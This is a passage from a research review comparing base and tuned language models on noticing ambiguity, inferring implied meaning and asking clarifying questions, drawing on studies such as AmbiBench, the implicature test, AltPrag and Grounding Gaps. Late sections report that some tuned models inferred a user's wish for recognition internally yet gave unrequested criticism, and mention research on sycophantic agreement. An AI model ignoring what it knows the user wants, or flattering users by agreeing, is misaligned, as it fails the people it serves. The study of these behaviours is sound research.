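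It is harder to judge whether davinci could already notice ambiguity, because the five labelled questions in the prompt may have taught it the difference between clear and ambiguous. Evidence from other tasks suggests that examples mainly show a model what kind of input to expect and which labels to choose from. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models, including the base version of davinci, on classification and multiple-choice questions. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences often lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

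*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task recognition, as opposed to task learning, in which the model picks up a new rule from the examples. One way to separate the two is to use meaningless labels, such as arbitrary symbols, and leave out any description of the task. CLAM's prompt names the task in every example, so recognition would be enough. If davinci relied on recognition, it had already learned some distinction between clear and unclear questions in pretraining. But Kuhn and colleagues didn't try random or meaningless labels, and correct labels sometimes matter. GPT-J, one of the models Min and colleagues tested, lost nearly 10% on classification when every label was wrong.

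Even if a model learned in pretraining to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, the distinction might be shallow. A model that answered "True" whenever it saw an unexplained pronoun or a vague noun phrase would do well on the trivia pairs without considering who "she" might be. When two people share a name, the prompt describes both, so the model doesn't have to know that a second Jack Shelton exists. ClariQ supplies no such help, but people rated its queries for how much clarification they need, which often depends on how broad they are. For example, "Find condos in Florida" counts as ambiguous. CLAM's results therefore provide little evidence about whether a base model can use its own knowledge to notice two readings of an ordinary-looking question.

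The choice of examples in the prompt adds noise to the results. Zhang and Choi asked LLaMA-2 each of 20,000 factual questions ten times, with different worked examples each time, and only 29% of the questions got the same answer every time. They therefore drew new examples for every test question. CLAM used one fixed prompt per dataset, and a different prompt might have moved davinci's results closer to the tuned model's or further from them.

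When a prompt fails to make a base model ask, the result is no easier to interpret. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested the parts of URIAL, the three-example assistant prompt, on Mistral 7B. The written rules made almost no difference, while adding examples steadily improved the first reply. A base model that ignores the rule "ask if the request is unclear" may therefore be ignoring written rules in general. URIAL's example answers, which Lin and colleagues styled by hand, cheerfully restate the question and then answer it. None of them asks for clarification, so a low rate of asking with this prompt would not be surprising.

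Base models also tend to do worse as a conversation goes on, which is when a clarifying question should help. Zhao and colleagues tested models on two-turn conversations, scoring each reply out of 10. Prompted with URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first reply and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned model scored 8.96 and 9.03. Some of the drop comes from the prompt, whose examples all stop after one exchange. With two-turn examples, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B improved from 5.31 to 6.44 on the second reply, though its tuned version scored 7.73. A base model might ask a good question and then fail to use the user's answer, and scoring only the final response would make the question look like the problem.

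### Newer base models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated CLAM's test on a newer base model, though recent work on ambiguity has used parts of it. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran CLAM's detection prompt for comparison, but only on tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma. In *Clarifying Ambiguities*, Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025) compared prompts for writing clarifying questions, including one in which the model first names the type of ambiguity. Their prompts request a question for every query, so they can't show whether the model can recognize when to ask. The direct evidence about base models therefore comes from davinci (2020) and LLaMA-2 (2023), both far weaker than current models.

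Repeating the test would now be fairly easy. Laubrock used OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, open models whose developers had published a checkpoint after each stage of tuning. One version of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT, so researchers could check whether SFT is needed for any change in how models handle unclear requests.

Studies of other behaviours have already addressed some of these prompting problems. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave base models the same three examples with and without their formatting to measure the formatting's effect. An ambiguity study could similarly vary whether any of the examples includes a clarifying question. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave base models three examples and tuned models an ordinary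 chat prompt in its main comparison. A further experiment used a single three-example prompt throughout while moving the weights step by step from the base model towards the tuned one, so any change in behaviour had to come from the weights.

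## Inferring what the user means, before and after tuning

To decide well whether to ask a clarifying question, a model first needs some idea of what the user probably means. Researchers have compared base and tuned models more closely on inferring meaning than on asking, mostly with tasks where a person would infer the answer without asking. The results conflict. In a 2022 study, base models did little better than chance at inferring what people imply in conversation, while tuned models did much better. In 2025, newer base models did far better than the earlier ones on the same test, though tuning still seemed to help models explain what a speaker meant.

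### AmbiBench: two rules that fit the same examples

Each sentence in AmbiBench, Tamkin and colleagues' test of task ambiguity, has two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The model must label sentences X or Y according to one feature, and the hard part is working out which one. The six features come in pairs: human or animal subject with indoor or outdoor location, religious leader with pronoun gender, and proper noun with negation. A program made the sentences from templates and assigned the letters at random. A model can't succeed just by recognising a familiar task, as davinci may have done when CLAM's prompt labelled questions "ambiguous".

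In the first experiment, the model was given two labelled sentences, one X and one Y, that fitted both rules equally well, and then had to label a third. The instruction before the sentences had two versions. The informative one named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise", and the uninformative one replaced the feature with "[category withheld]". Each model answered 720 prompts with each version. Tamkin and colleagues also showed the same text to people hired through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, with a new person for every prompt so that nobody could learn from earlier ones.

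When the feature was withheld, people and many of the models got about half the answers right, as they would by guessing. Some base models did worse because they answered with other letters, such as Z. But when the hidden feature was negation, people were right every time. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable. People can leave things out when they talk to each other because they share defaults like this one, which the models lacked.

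When the instructions named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 came close. The other models did fairly poorly. These included two very large base models (davinci and AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo) and OpenAI's smaller models trained on human feedback data, so neither size nor feedback data was enough alone. However, this experiment mostly tests whether a model follows a written rule, and the URIAL experiments of Zhao and colleagues suggest that base models respond much more to examples than to rules.

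The second experiment tested inference more directly by having the model label 20 sentences without being told which feature determined the labels. It guessed each label before seeing the right one. Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses at random until the examples rule out one of the two features and then makes no mistakes. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the people, who did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie, one of OpenAI's smaller base models. Davinci did worse than curie, despite being larger. Training on feedback data lowered accuracy at curie's size and raised it greatly at davinci's. All the models fell well short of the ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best result superhuman, since their participants may have been tired or distracted by the end of the 20 sentences.

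"Human feedback data" is used loosely here to cover the data from OpenAI's published work on instruction following and highly rated outputs from OpenAI's models. Kuhn and colleagues described text-davinci-002 as a model with supervised fine-tuning only, so the comparison can't show whether preference training helps a model infer what a user wants. It also can't show what tuning did to davinci, because text-davinci-002 may have started from a different base model.

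Laubrock's study of authorship judgments gives some reason to expect that tuning changes how models weigh evidence. Laubrock told models what share of the texts came from an AI. Base models adjusted their estimates less than the stated share warranted, and most tuned models adjusted theirs more. If this carries over to requests, a base model told that most people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York would give that information too little weight, and a tuned model would give it too much.

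### What 272 training examples changed

OpenAI had reported that some of its training prompts combined an instruction with a few worked examples. Tamkin and colleagues guessed that feedback data helped because some of these instructions were ambiguous, which could have taught the model to choose an interpretation by checking the examples.

To test this, they fine-tuned davinci on AmbiBench prompts. They trained it on four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two, rotating the split so that each pair of features was tested once. Each training set had 272 prompts, 68 per task, and each prompt contained 4 to 20 labelled sentences, for a total of roughly 3,300 short sentences. The fine-tuned models matched text-davinci-002 on features absent from their training. They seemed to do better than it over the first eight sentences, which brought them closer to the ideal learner.

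They also fine-tuned davinci on a control set in which only one feature varied within a prompt. A prompt might mix animals and humans but keep every location indoors. This set used the same letters, layout and kinds of feature but produced no improvement, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. The ambiguous prompts presumably taught davinci to keep considering both rules until a later sentence contradicted one.

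It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning taught davinci a new skill or brought out an existing one. The experiment can't show that the ability was latent in the strict sense, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Davinci had also not become good at the task when given twenty labelled sentences in the prompt. But 272 prompts is very little training, and the improvement carried over to new features. If davinci had lacked the skill altogether, it would probably have needed many more examples and kept improving with more of them.

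Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed measuring this by degree, using the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score. The templates behind the 272 prompts are simple enough that a short program could probably regenerate them, fine-tune davinci and reach the higher accuracy. By this measure, davinci already had most of what the task needed. On other tasks, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretraining made strong performance reachable and that tuning mainly shortened the program needed to reach it.

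But a short program may either switch on an existing routine or teach a new one that is simple, such as "discard any rule that a labelled sentence contradicts". A better test would put a few complete, solved AmbiBench exercises in davinci's prompt, followed by a new one with different features. If davinci then did as well as the fine-tuned models, the skill would count as latent.

AmbiBench tests a narrow skill. It offers only two possible rules, and its sentences all come from similar templates. The model must also output a letter every time, so the test measures how well it infers the intended reading but can't show whether it notices that two readings remain possible.

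### The implicature test

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. If Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies "I have to work", he means no. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether language models make this inference. They gave a model the exchange with "which means no" at the end, and then the same exchange with "which means yes". The model passed if it assigned the first version a higher probability:

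p(exchange, "which means no") > p(exchange, "which means yes").

This method suits base models because it doesn't require them to follow an instruction or write an answer. Ruis and colleagues used 600 exchanges in six wordings, with up to 30 worked examples before the real case. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not expose probabilities, so they had to write "yes" or "no".

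They compared base models with three kinds of tuned model. The first was trained on ordinary conversations, the second on standard test datasets with one instruction written for each dataset, and the third on much more varied data in which every example had its own instruction. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Training | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
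| GPT-3 175B | Base | 57.7% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere 52B | Base | 58.5% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot 2.7B | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 11B | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| Cohere Command 52B | Varied instructions | 60.2% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | Varied instructions | 70.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | Varied instructions | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% |

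Without examples, the base models scored between 51% and 61%. Most of the models trained on varied instructions scored between 70% and 82%. BlenderBot and Flan-T5 were also tuned but did no better than base models, so tuning alone was evidently not enough.

The two Cohere models are the most informative comparison, because the company made Command by fine-tuning that base model. Without examples they differed by less than two points, but Command led by almost ten with one example and slightly more with five. Ruis and colleagues doubt that a single example could teach a model to understand implicature, and think it mostly showed Command that the answer should be yes or no. In support of this, neither Command nor text-davinci-001 did worse when the examples had random labels. But the base model saw the same examples and still scored about ten points lower, so tuning had added something beyond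 the answer format. This is only one pair of models, and Cohere did not publish exactly how it trained Command.

Reasoning in writing before answering also helped some tuned models. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 86.5%, level with the average person. It had previously failed one exchange in every wording, in which "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" is answered with "You can't rely on it," implying that there is a bus. With written reasoning, GPT-4 got it right in five of six wordings. The method did not help the two families of base models that Ruis and colleagues tried it on.

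They concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced this kind of understanding, though much larger models might acquire it. By linear extrapolation, they estimated that GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people, and Cohere Command 125 billion.

### Newer base models on the same test

Newer base models improved while staying far smaller. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the implicature test without worked examples on two families of base model, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data. OLMo 2 scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters, 70.5% with 13 billion and 75.5% with 32 billion. Qwen3 scored 63.8% with 0.6 billion and 69.5% with 4 billion. The largest OLMo 2 base model therefore beat text-davinci-002, which had scored 70.6% under the same conditions, but remained about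 11 points behind people.

These results contain no tuned models. They show that base models have improved, but not how much tuning would still add on this test.

For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues built a new dataset, AltPrag. Each item gives two replies that mean the same thing but have a different effect. Asked "Are you going to the gym?", a colleague might say "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model must explain what the speaker intends by one of the replies and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. They then doubled the number by adding a copy of each item with the replies in the opposite order.

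They tested 22 models. For six model families they had a version from each of three stages: after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO. The other four were Qwen3 base models of different sizes. Every model received the URIAL prompt, whose worked examples have nothing to do with speakers' intentions, and GPT-4.1 graded the explanations against the references. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and after DPO the models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from two stages of the same model and picked the better one:

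| Model | SFT beats base | DPO beats SFT | DPO beats base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tülu 3) | 61% | 90% | 89% |

Each stage improved on the one before, except that the 32B base model beat its SFT version 57% of the time. The shared prompt, URIAL, may be part of the reason. It was made for base models, and SFT models, which are trained on a chat format, may have gained less from it. But this would have affected all six families, so the prompt can't explain why only the largest OLMo 2 model showed the reversal. Ai2 tuned all the models in the table, so the pattern may also partly reflect its methods.

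### Why newer base models do better

Size can't explain the gap between the two studies, since a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by 14 points. Within a family, larger models tended to do better. Llama 3.1 70B beat Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta pretrained on the same data, in 66% of comparisons on AltPrag. OLMo 2 13B scored below the 7B model on the implicature test, but only by about seven of the 600 exchanges, which could be chance.

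Size may also affect how much tuning adds. Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *PUB*, compared base and tuned models on 14 tasks about implied meaning, including indirect answers, sarcasm and unstated assumptions. Tuning helped the smaller models considerably, whereas larger Llama 2 base models came close to their chat versions. They reported each model's best score across four ways of prompting, so a base model's low score is less likely to be due only to an unsuitable prompt. People still did better on most tasks. In one exchange, a colleague answered a question about dinner plans with "I have reservations at the new French place." The 70B base model took this as "yes, but with some conditions", correctly recognising the yes but adding conditions the colleague hadn't implied.

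Yu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to more training data. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Ai2 trained OLMo 2 on 4 to 6 trillion, depending on model size. On AltPrag, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters scored 6.48 and OLMo 2 with 7 billion scored 6.13. On the implicature test, the same OLMo 2 model scored higher, with 71.7% to Qwen3's 67.3%. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, and Ai2's choice of data may also have mattered.

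There is also evidence that more text helps models trained on very little. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tested such models alongside one trained on 3 trillion tokens. The 2,250 test items concerned the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, informal rules of conversation such as being truthful and relevant. Speakers can openly break these rules to imply something, as with sarcasm. Some of the skills tested tended to be linked in models with little training data, and the link weakened with more data.

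Newer models may also have seen the test, since George and Mamidi published the exchanges in 2020 and later web data could contain them along with the answers. Larger models tend to memorise more, so leaked answers could also give them higher scores. Ai2 removed documents that overlapped with its own tests from one source of OLMo 2's instruction data, but the tests listed in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) don't include the implicature exchanges. Anyone could search Ai2's published training data for the exchanges, but nobody appears to have done so. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) covers only pretrained models, so it is also unclear whether tuning makes a model better at using answers it has memorised. AltPrag is less open to this problem because GPT-4o wrote its replies for the test, and base models still did reasonably well on it.

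### Assistant text in the training data of base models

Another possible reason is that newer base models have already been trained on text that resembles an assistant's answers. Developers now often end pretraining with mid-training, a short stage on selected data. The model still only predicts the next token, but the text may include instructions paired with good responses.

For OLMo 2 7B, 16.6% of the 50 billion mid-training tokens came from FLAN, a large collection of tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. That is about 8 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the model's total training data. FLAN's share was 16.7% in the 100-billion-token mix and 11.3% in the 300-billion-token mix that Ai2 used for the larger models. According to *OLMoE* (2024), the January 2025 version of that model also used the 100-billion-token mix. Ai2 selected web pages for mid-training partly with a classifier trained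 with simple Reddit explanations and demonstrations of assistant answers as examples of good pages, so even the ordinary web text in this stage leans towards pages that resemble an assistant's answers.

Ai2 went further with its next models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training mix with 5.0% FLAN and 1.1% Tülu 3 SFT data, which Ai2 had assembled to turn base models into assistants. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore trained on about a billion tokens of the kind of data that other models are first trained on during SFT. If it asks a user a good clarifying question, it may have learned to do so from examples of an assistant.

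A small amount of mid-training data can make a large difference. During mid-training, OLMo 2 7B rose from 24.1% to 67.5% on a set of school maths problems, and from 53.0% to 62.9% on average across Ai2's main tests. In one experiment, Ai2 replaced most of the code and maths text in the mix with more web text, FLAN and question-and-answer pages. The score on 200 maths problems rose from 28.5% to 46.0%, while the averages on multiple-choice tests barely changed. Whether mid-training helps with implied meaning may also depend on the task.

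The older studies found different effects from FLAN. On the implicature test, Flan-T5 did about as well as the base models, which would make FLAN an unlikely reason for OLMo 2's higher scores. But in *PUB*, Flan-T5 scored close to people on many tasks and far above the T5 model it started from. The two studies used different tasks and formats, and *PUB* scored every model with its best prompt.

Ai2 scored OLMo 2 on its own tests before and after mid-training, and someone could do the same with the implicature test. If the model scored about 70% before mid-training, ordinary web text would be enough to explain the result. If the score jumped during mid-training, part of the apparent gain in pretraining would come from assistant-like text. No published study appears to have made this comparison. The comparison wouldn't be possible for Qwen3, because Alibaba has not released the training data.

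### A grader that may prefer polished answers

The grader may account for some of the gains that tuning produced on AltPrag, but it can't have affected the implicature test, which compares probabilities. GPT-4o wrote AltPrag's reference explanations, and GPT-4.1 judged the models' explanations against them. GPT-4o also supplied the preferences for OLMo 2's DPO stage by rating answers from a pool of models for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. Ai2 then trained OLMo 2 towards the highest-rated answers. A model tuned this way would do well with a grader from the same company even if it had not become better at inferring what people mean.

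In Ai2's own evaluations of OLMo 2 13B, the gains from DPO looked different with and without an AI judge. On AlpacaEval 2, in which the judge compares responses to ordinary requests, the model won 11.5% of comparisons after SFT and 38.3% after DPO. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 68.0% before DPO and 67.9% after. But DPO also improved some results that didn't depend on a judge, raising the model's score on the school maths problems from 76.3% to 82.3%.

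To check GPT-4.1's judgments, Yu and colleagues had two trained raters score 150 explanations and compare 150 pairs. The raters mostly agreed with the model. For the pairs, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.56 and 0.73. It was lowest for base models against SFT models. So the preference for tuned models' explanations isn't just a quirk of GPT-4.1, although people can also favour clear and confident writing.

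AltPrag requires models to infer an intention and explain it well in a paragraph. A base model might infer the intention but explain it badly, and the grader would count this the same as failing to infer it. A good prompt may have given the 32B base model enough of the writing style for its inferences to show. Separating the two abilities requires a measure that doesn't depend on how well the model writes.

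### Signs of intent inside base models

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used a probe to test whether models represent what someone wants when they share something they made. Each pair of prompts ended with the same message, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The sentence before it showed whether the person wanted praise or criticism. Kwon trained the probe on the model's internal state at the end of the message, using seven phrasings of the wish, and tested it on an eighth. A classifier that saw only which words appeared did no better than chance.

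The probe was right 99% of the time on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, almost exactly as often as on the tuned versions. This is strong evidence that tuning didn't create the distinction, but weaker evidence that the models infer what the person wants, because the person nearly states it, as in "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now". In a harder version, the person only hinted at the wish, for example by saying that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe was right in 87% to 95% of these cases across six tuned models, compared with 65% for the classifier that saw only the words. Kwon reports base-model results only for the easier version.

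Three of the six tuned models often failed to act on the user's wish even though they represented it internally. When the user wanted recognition, these models respected that wish only 57% to 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. A test based only on replies would not have detected what they had inferred about the user.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar continuity in models' tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. It compared the most important attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, in Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning. Seven of the top ten heads in an early group and nine of the top ten in a late group were the same in both versions. The strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, so tuning mostly strengthened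 what was already there. The parallel to unclear requests is indirect, though agreeing with a user also requires a model to pick up the user's view.

Current tuned models often resolve underspecified instructions as a person would expect. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed building instructions that sometimes left out a detail. When the speaker, "Pragmatic Pia", relied on them to fill it in sensibly, GPT did so 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%, without being shown examples. The test did not include the base versions of these models, which their developers keep private.

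A second speaker, "Literal Lisa", often did not mean what the context suggested. Even after feedback that the natural reading was probably wrong for her, Claude chose it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. In AmbiBench terms, the models had a good default rule but were slow to drop it when the examples contradicted it.

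## How often models ask, before and after preference training

A model that can infer what a user means may still not ask when it is unsure. Most of the direct evidence that preference training suppresses asking comes from one paper, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). "Grounding" is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other. The researchers counted how often models ask questions in conversations where people ask them, then repeated the count at successive stages of training.

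### Replaying human conversations

Shaikh and colleagues looked for three kinds of message. A clarification checks what the other person meant. For example, a student says being leader of the class is like being president or mayor, and the teacher asks "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up accepts what the other person said and asks for more. When someone says friends at work are upset that they are leaving for a new job, a supporter might ask whether the person is happy about the job. An acknowledgement only signals understanding, as in "I see".

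Putting "O.K." in front of a question helps tell follow-ups from clarifications. "O.K., are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up, while "O.K., do you mean a head girl?" sounds awkward, so it is a clarification. Both can count as clarifying questions in the sense used so far, because a follow-up may ask for something an underspecified request left out.

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections in which one participant had an expert role: crowd workers giving emotional support, teachers giving English lessons in a chatroom, and people persuading others to donate to charity. Before each of the expert's messages, they gave a model the conversation so far, with a short instruction such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. They never added the model's messages to the transcript, so each expert message has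 a counterpart that a model wrote from the same context.

GPT-4 sorted all the messages into types. Its F1 score averaged 0.89 against the researchers' own labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For clarifications in emotional support, the score was 0.75, based on five examples.

### Frequency and placement

The first measure is how often each kind of message occurs, as a share of the expert's turns. The table shows this share for people and for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

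| | Support: people | Support: GPT-3.5 | Lessons: people | Lessons: GPT-3.5 | Persuasion: people | Persuasion: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 3.05% | 0% | 3.77% | 0.57% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Follow-up | 27.87% | 10.78% | 12.04% | 11.56% | 8.18% | 1.66% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.05% | 16.59% | 5.68% | 6.11% | 1.8% |

The second measure is whether the model asks on the same turns as the person. Simple agreement would be misleading here. If two speakers each ask for clarification on 3% of turns, chosen at random, they still agree 94% of the time, because on most turns neither of them asks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

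κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of turns on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one asks. A model that never asks scores 0, and so does one that always asks. Shaikh and colleagues multiply κ by 100, as do the figures below.

In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers, but its agreement with them on when to ask was low (κ = 16.75). Across the three collections, κ averaged 10.73 for follow-ups and 0.23 for clarifications.

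People don't agree perfectly either. Shaikh and colleagues recruited therapists and counsellors and had two of them each write the next message at the same 50 points in the emotional support conversations. Their κ was 35.66 for follow-ups and 48.45 for clarifications, both far above GPT-3.5's. But the clarification figure rests on four messages, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that it may be inflated. It is exactly what the formula gives if one counsellor asked for clarification three times, the other asked once, and both asked at the same point once, so it is a weak standard for judging a model.

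Clarifications are rare in other conversations too. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, classified messages from logs of real chatbot use and found that the assistants asked for clarification on 2% of their turns. The rate was also 2% in a comparison set where a person played the assistant. So a low rate alone doesn't show that training has damaged a model.

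### Mistral 7B, checkpoint by checkpoint

GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older-style OpenAI model, asked follow-up questions on 29.35% of the supporters' turns, about as often as people did. GPT-4 asked them on only 12.26%, which made Shaikh and colleagues suspect that newer training methods reduce follow-up questions. Requests for clarification didn't show the same pattern, with GPT-3.5 Instruct making them on 0.12% of turns and GPT-4 on 0.35%. Because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models, the researchers next studied an open one.

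They fine-tuned Mistral 7B in two stages, following the recipe for Zephyr, an open assistant. The first stage was SFT on UltraChat, a collection of model-written conversations. The second was DPO on UltraFeedback, which a language model had rated. They saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints in each stage and ran the emotional support conversations through every one.

During SFT, κ showed no trend for any kind of message. During DPO, κ fell as training went on, and its correlation with training steps was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements. A correlation of −0.78 means the decline was fairly steady, but it does not measure how large the decline was. The ten checkpoints come from a single run, each starting where the last stopped, so they are much weaker evidence than ten separate training runs would be.

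To check other data and another algorithm, Shaikh and colleagues used the Archangel models. Other researchers had trained these from Meta's Llama 7B on human preferences, including ratings of assistant replies and of Reddit posts, using PPO for one version and DPO for another. The paper's main text compares the preference-trained versions with the SFT version, but its appendix also scores the untuned Llama model. The paper gives no such score for untuned Mistral.

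| Emotional support conversations | Clarification rate | Clarification κ | Follow-up rate | Follow-up κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.05% | 48.45 | 27.87% | 36.41 |
| Llama 7B, untuned | 3.01% | 14.47 | 15.59% | 18.23 |
| Llama 7B, SFT | 2.24% | 14.44 | 15.21% | 19.12 |
| Llama 7B, SFT and PPO | 2.58% | 6.52 | 12.12% | 13.24 |
| Llama 7B, SFT and DPO | 2.11% | 5.19 | 11.21% | 12.13 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 0.47% | 12.39 | 20.03% | 18.48 |
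| Mistral 7B, SFT and DPO | 0.93% | 9.79 | 15.99% | 15.25 |

The Llama rows seem to fit suppression well, since the base model placed its clarifications as well as the SFT model did, and both kinds of preference training cut κ by more than half. But the models did not simply stop asking for clarification, because PPO raised Llama's rate from 2.24% to 2.58% and DPO doubled Mistral's.

### How few questions the result rests on

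These percentages represent very few questions. Each emotional support conversation had 22 messages, about half from the supporter, so the models had at most about 1,100 turns. Assuming 1,100 turns, people asked for clarification about 34 times, while Mistral did so about five times after SFT and ten times after DPO.

Given how often the model and the human supporter each ask, κ determines how many of their questions fall on the same turns. For Mistral, that number is two or three both before and after DPO. DPO lowered κ by adding about five questions on other turns, but it doesn't seem to have made the model miss moments when people ask. Even the drop in κ is uncertain, since the 95% intervals are 12.39 ± 16.1 before DPO and 9.79 ± 12.7 after. Some decline was likely even if DPO had no effect, because Shaikh and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest κ, and the highest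 of ten noisy scores is usually partly luck.

The same calculation for Llama gives about six shared clarifications for the untuned model, five after SFT, three after PPO and two after DPO. The suppression hypothesis predicts this decline, but differences of two or three turns in a thousand could easily be due to chance.

The results for follow-up questions are more reliable because follow-ups are several times more common. They became rarer and less well placed after preference training in both model families, with both PPO and DPO. This is reasonable evidence that these preference datasets reduced question-asking in general. But follow-ups have less to do with ambiguity, because by definition the speaker has already understood what was said.

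Part of the decline may come from the test. A base model receives a long transcript in which a human supporter has been asking questions and only has to continue in the same style, which would explain why untuned Llama asked for clarification at almost exactly the human rate. An assistant's trained style may override the transcript's style, and κ would then fall even if the model were no worse at judging when to ask. Preference training also tends to make replies longer, and each message got a single label, so a question inside a long piece of advice might not have been counted.

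Nobody labelled which of the supporters' turns followed an ambiguous message, either. When Shaikh and colleagues read 160 turns in which a person used one of the three kinds of message and GPT-3.5 did not, only 7.58% involved resolving a specific ambiguity. In one, a student mentioned the abbreviation "121", meaning one-to-one lessons. The teacher asked whether the student was saying that it was informal, while GPT-3.5 explained when to use it without asking. More often, the person was showing empathy or keeping the conversation going. The experiment therefore measures how closely a model follows one supporter's habits, which is only loosely related to whether it recognises that a request has two readings.

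### Questions in the preference data

Shaikh and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. They searched the assistant's responses for questions of any kind and found them in 11.83% of UltraChat samples. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of dispreferred ones. With so many responses, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

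This fits the idea that raters who see only the first reply tend to favour direct answers. Still, preferred responses contained a question only a quarter less often, and the count includes rhetorical questions, polite offers of more help and questions inside stories the user had asked for. Weak responses may also contain more questions for unrelated reasons, such as repeating the user's question back. Testing whether raters penalised the question itself would require comparing responses that were otherwise equally good. The count also covers only the data used for Mistral, whereas clarification κ fell most in Llama, which learned from different ratings.

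Later papers have treated the link as better established than this. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) cite the result when they say that current alignment methods such as RLHF probably inhibit this kind of dialogue, but they don't test that claim because they start from an already tuned Mistral 7B. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely ask when real users leave out critical information. They blame training that rewards direct answers to single messages, but they evaluated only tuned models, seven in all, so their results can't show whether training made the models ask less or they already rarely asked.

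### Prompts that make models ask too much

If preference training had only changed a model's default, an instruction to ask might restore the old behaviour. Shaikh and colleagues wrote such an instruction for GPT-3.5, based on the mistakes they had found. They told the model to ask clarification questions to verify understanding or resolve an ambiguity, to ask follow-up questions, and to give acknowledgements. They also told it to use these carefully, like a trained therapist, and not to overuse them.

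With this prompt, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions on 42.32% of turns, up from 10.76% and about one and a half times as often as people. Its follow-ups were also better placed, as κ for follow-ups rose from 12.47 to 26.41, the highest of any model tested. Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless judge that the prompt brought little improvement in agreement.

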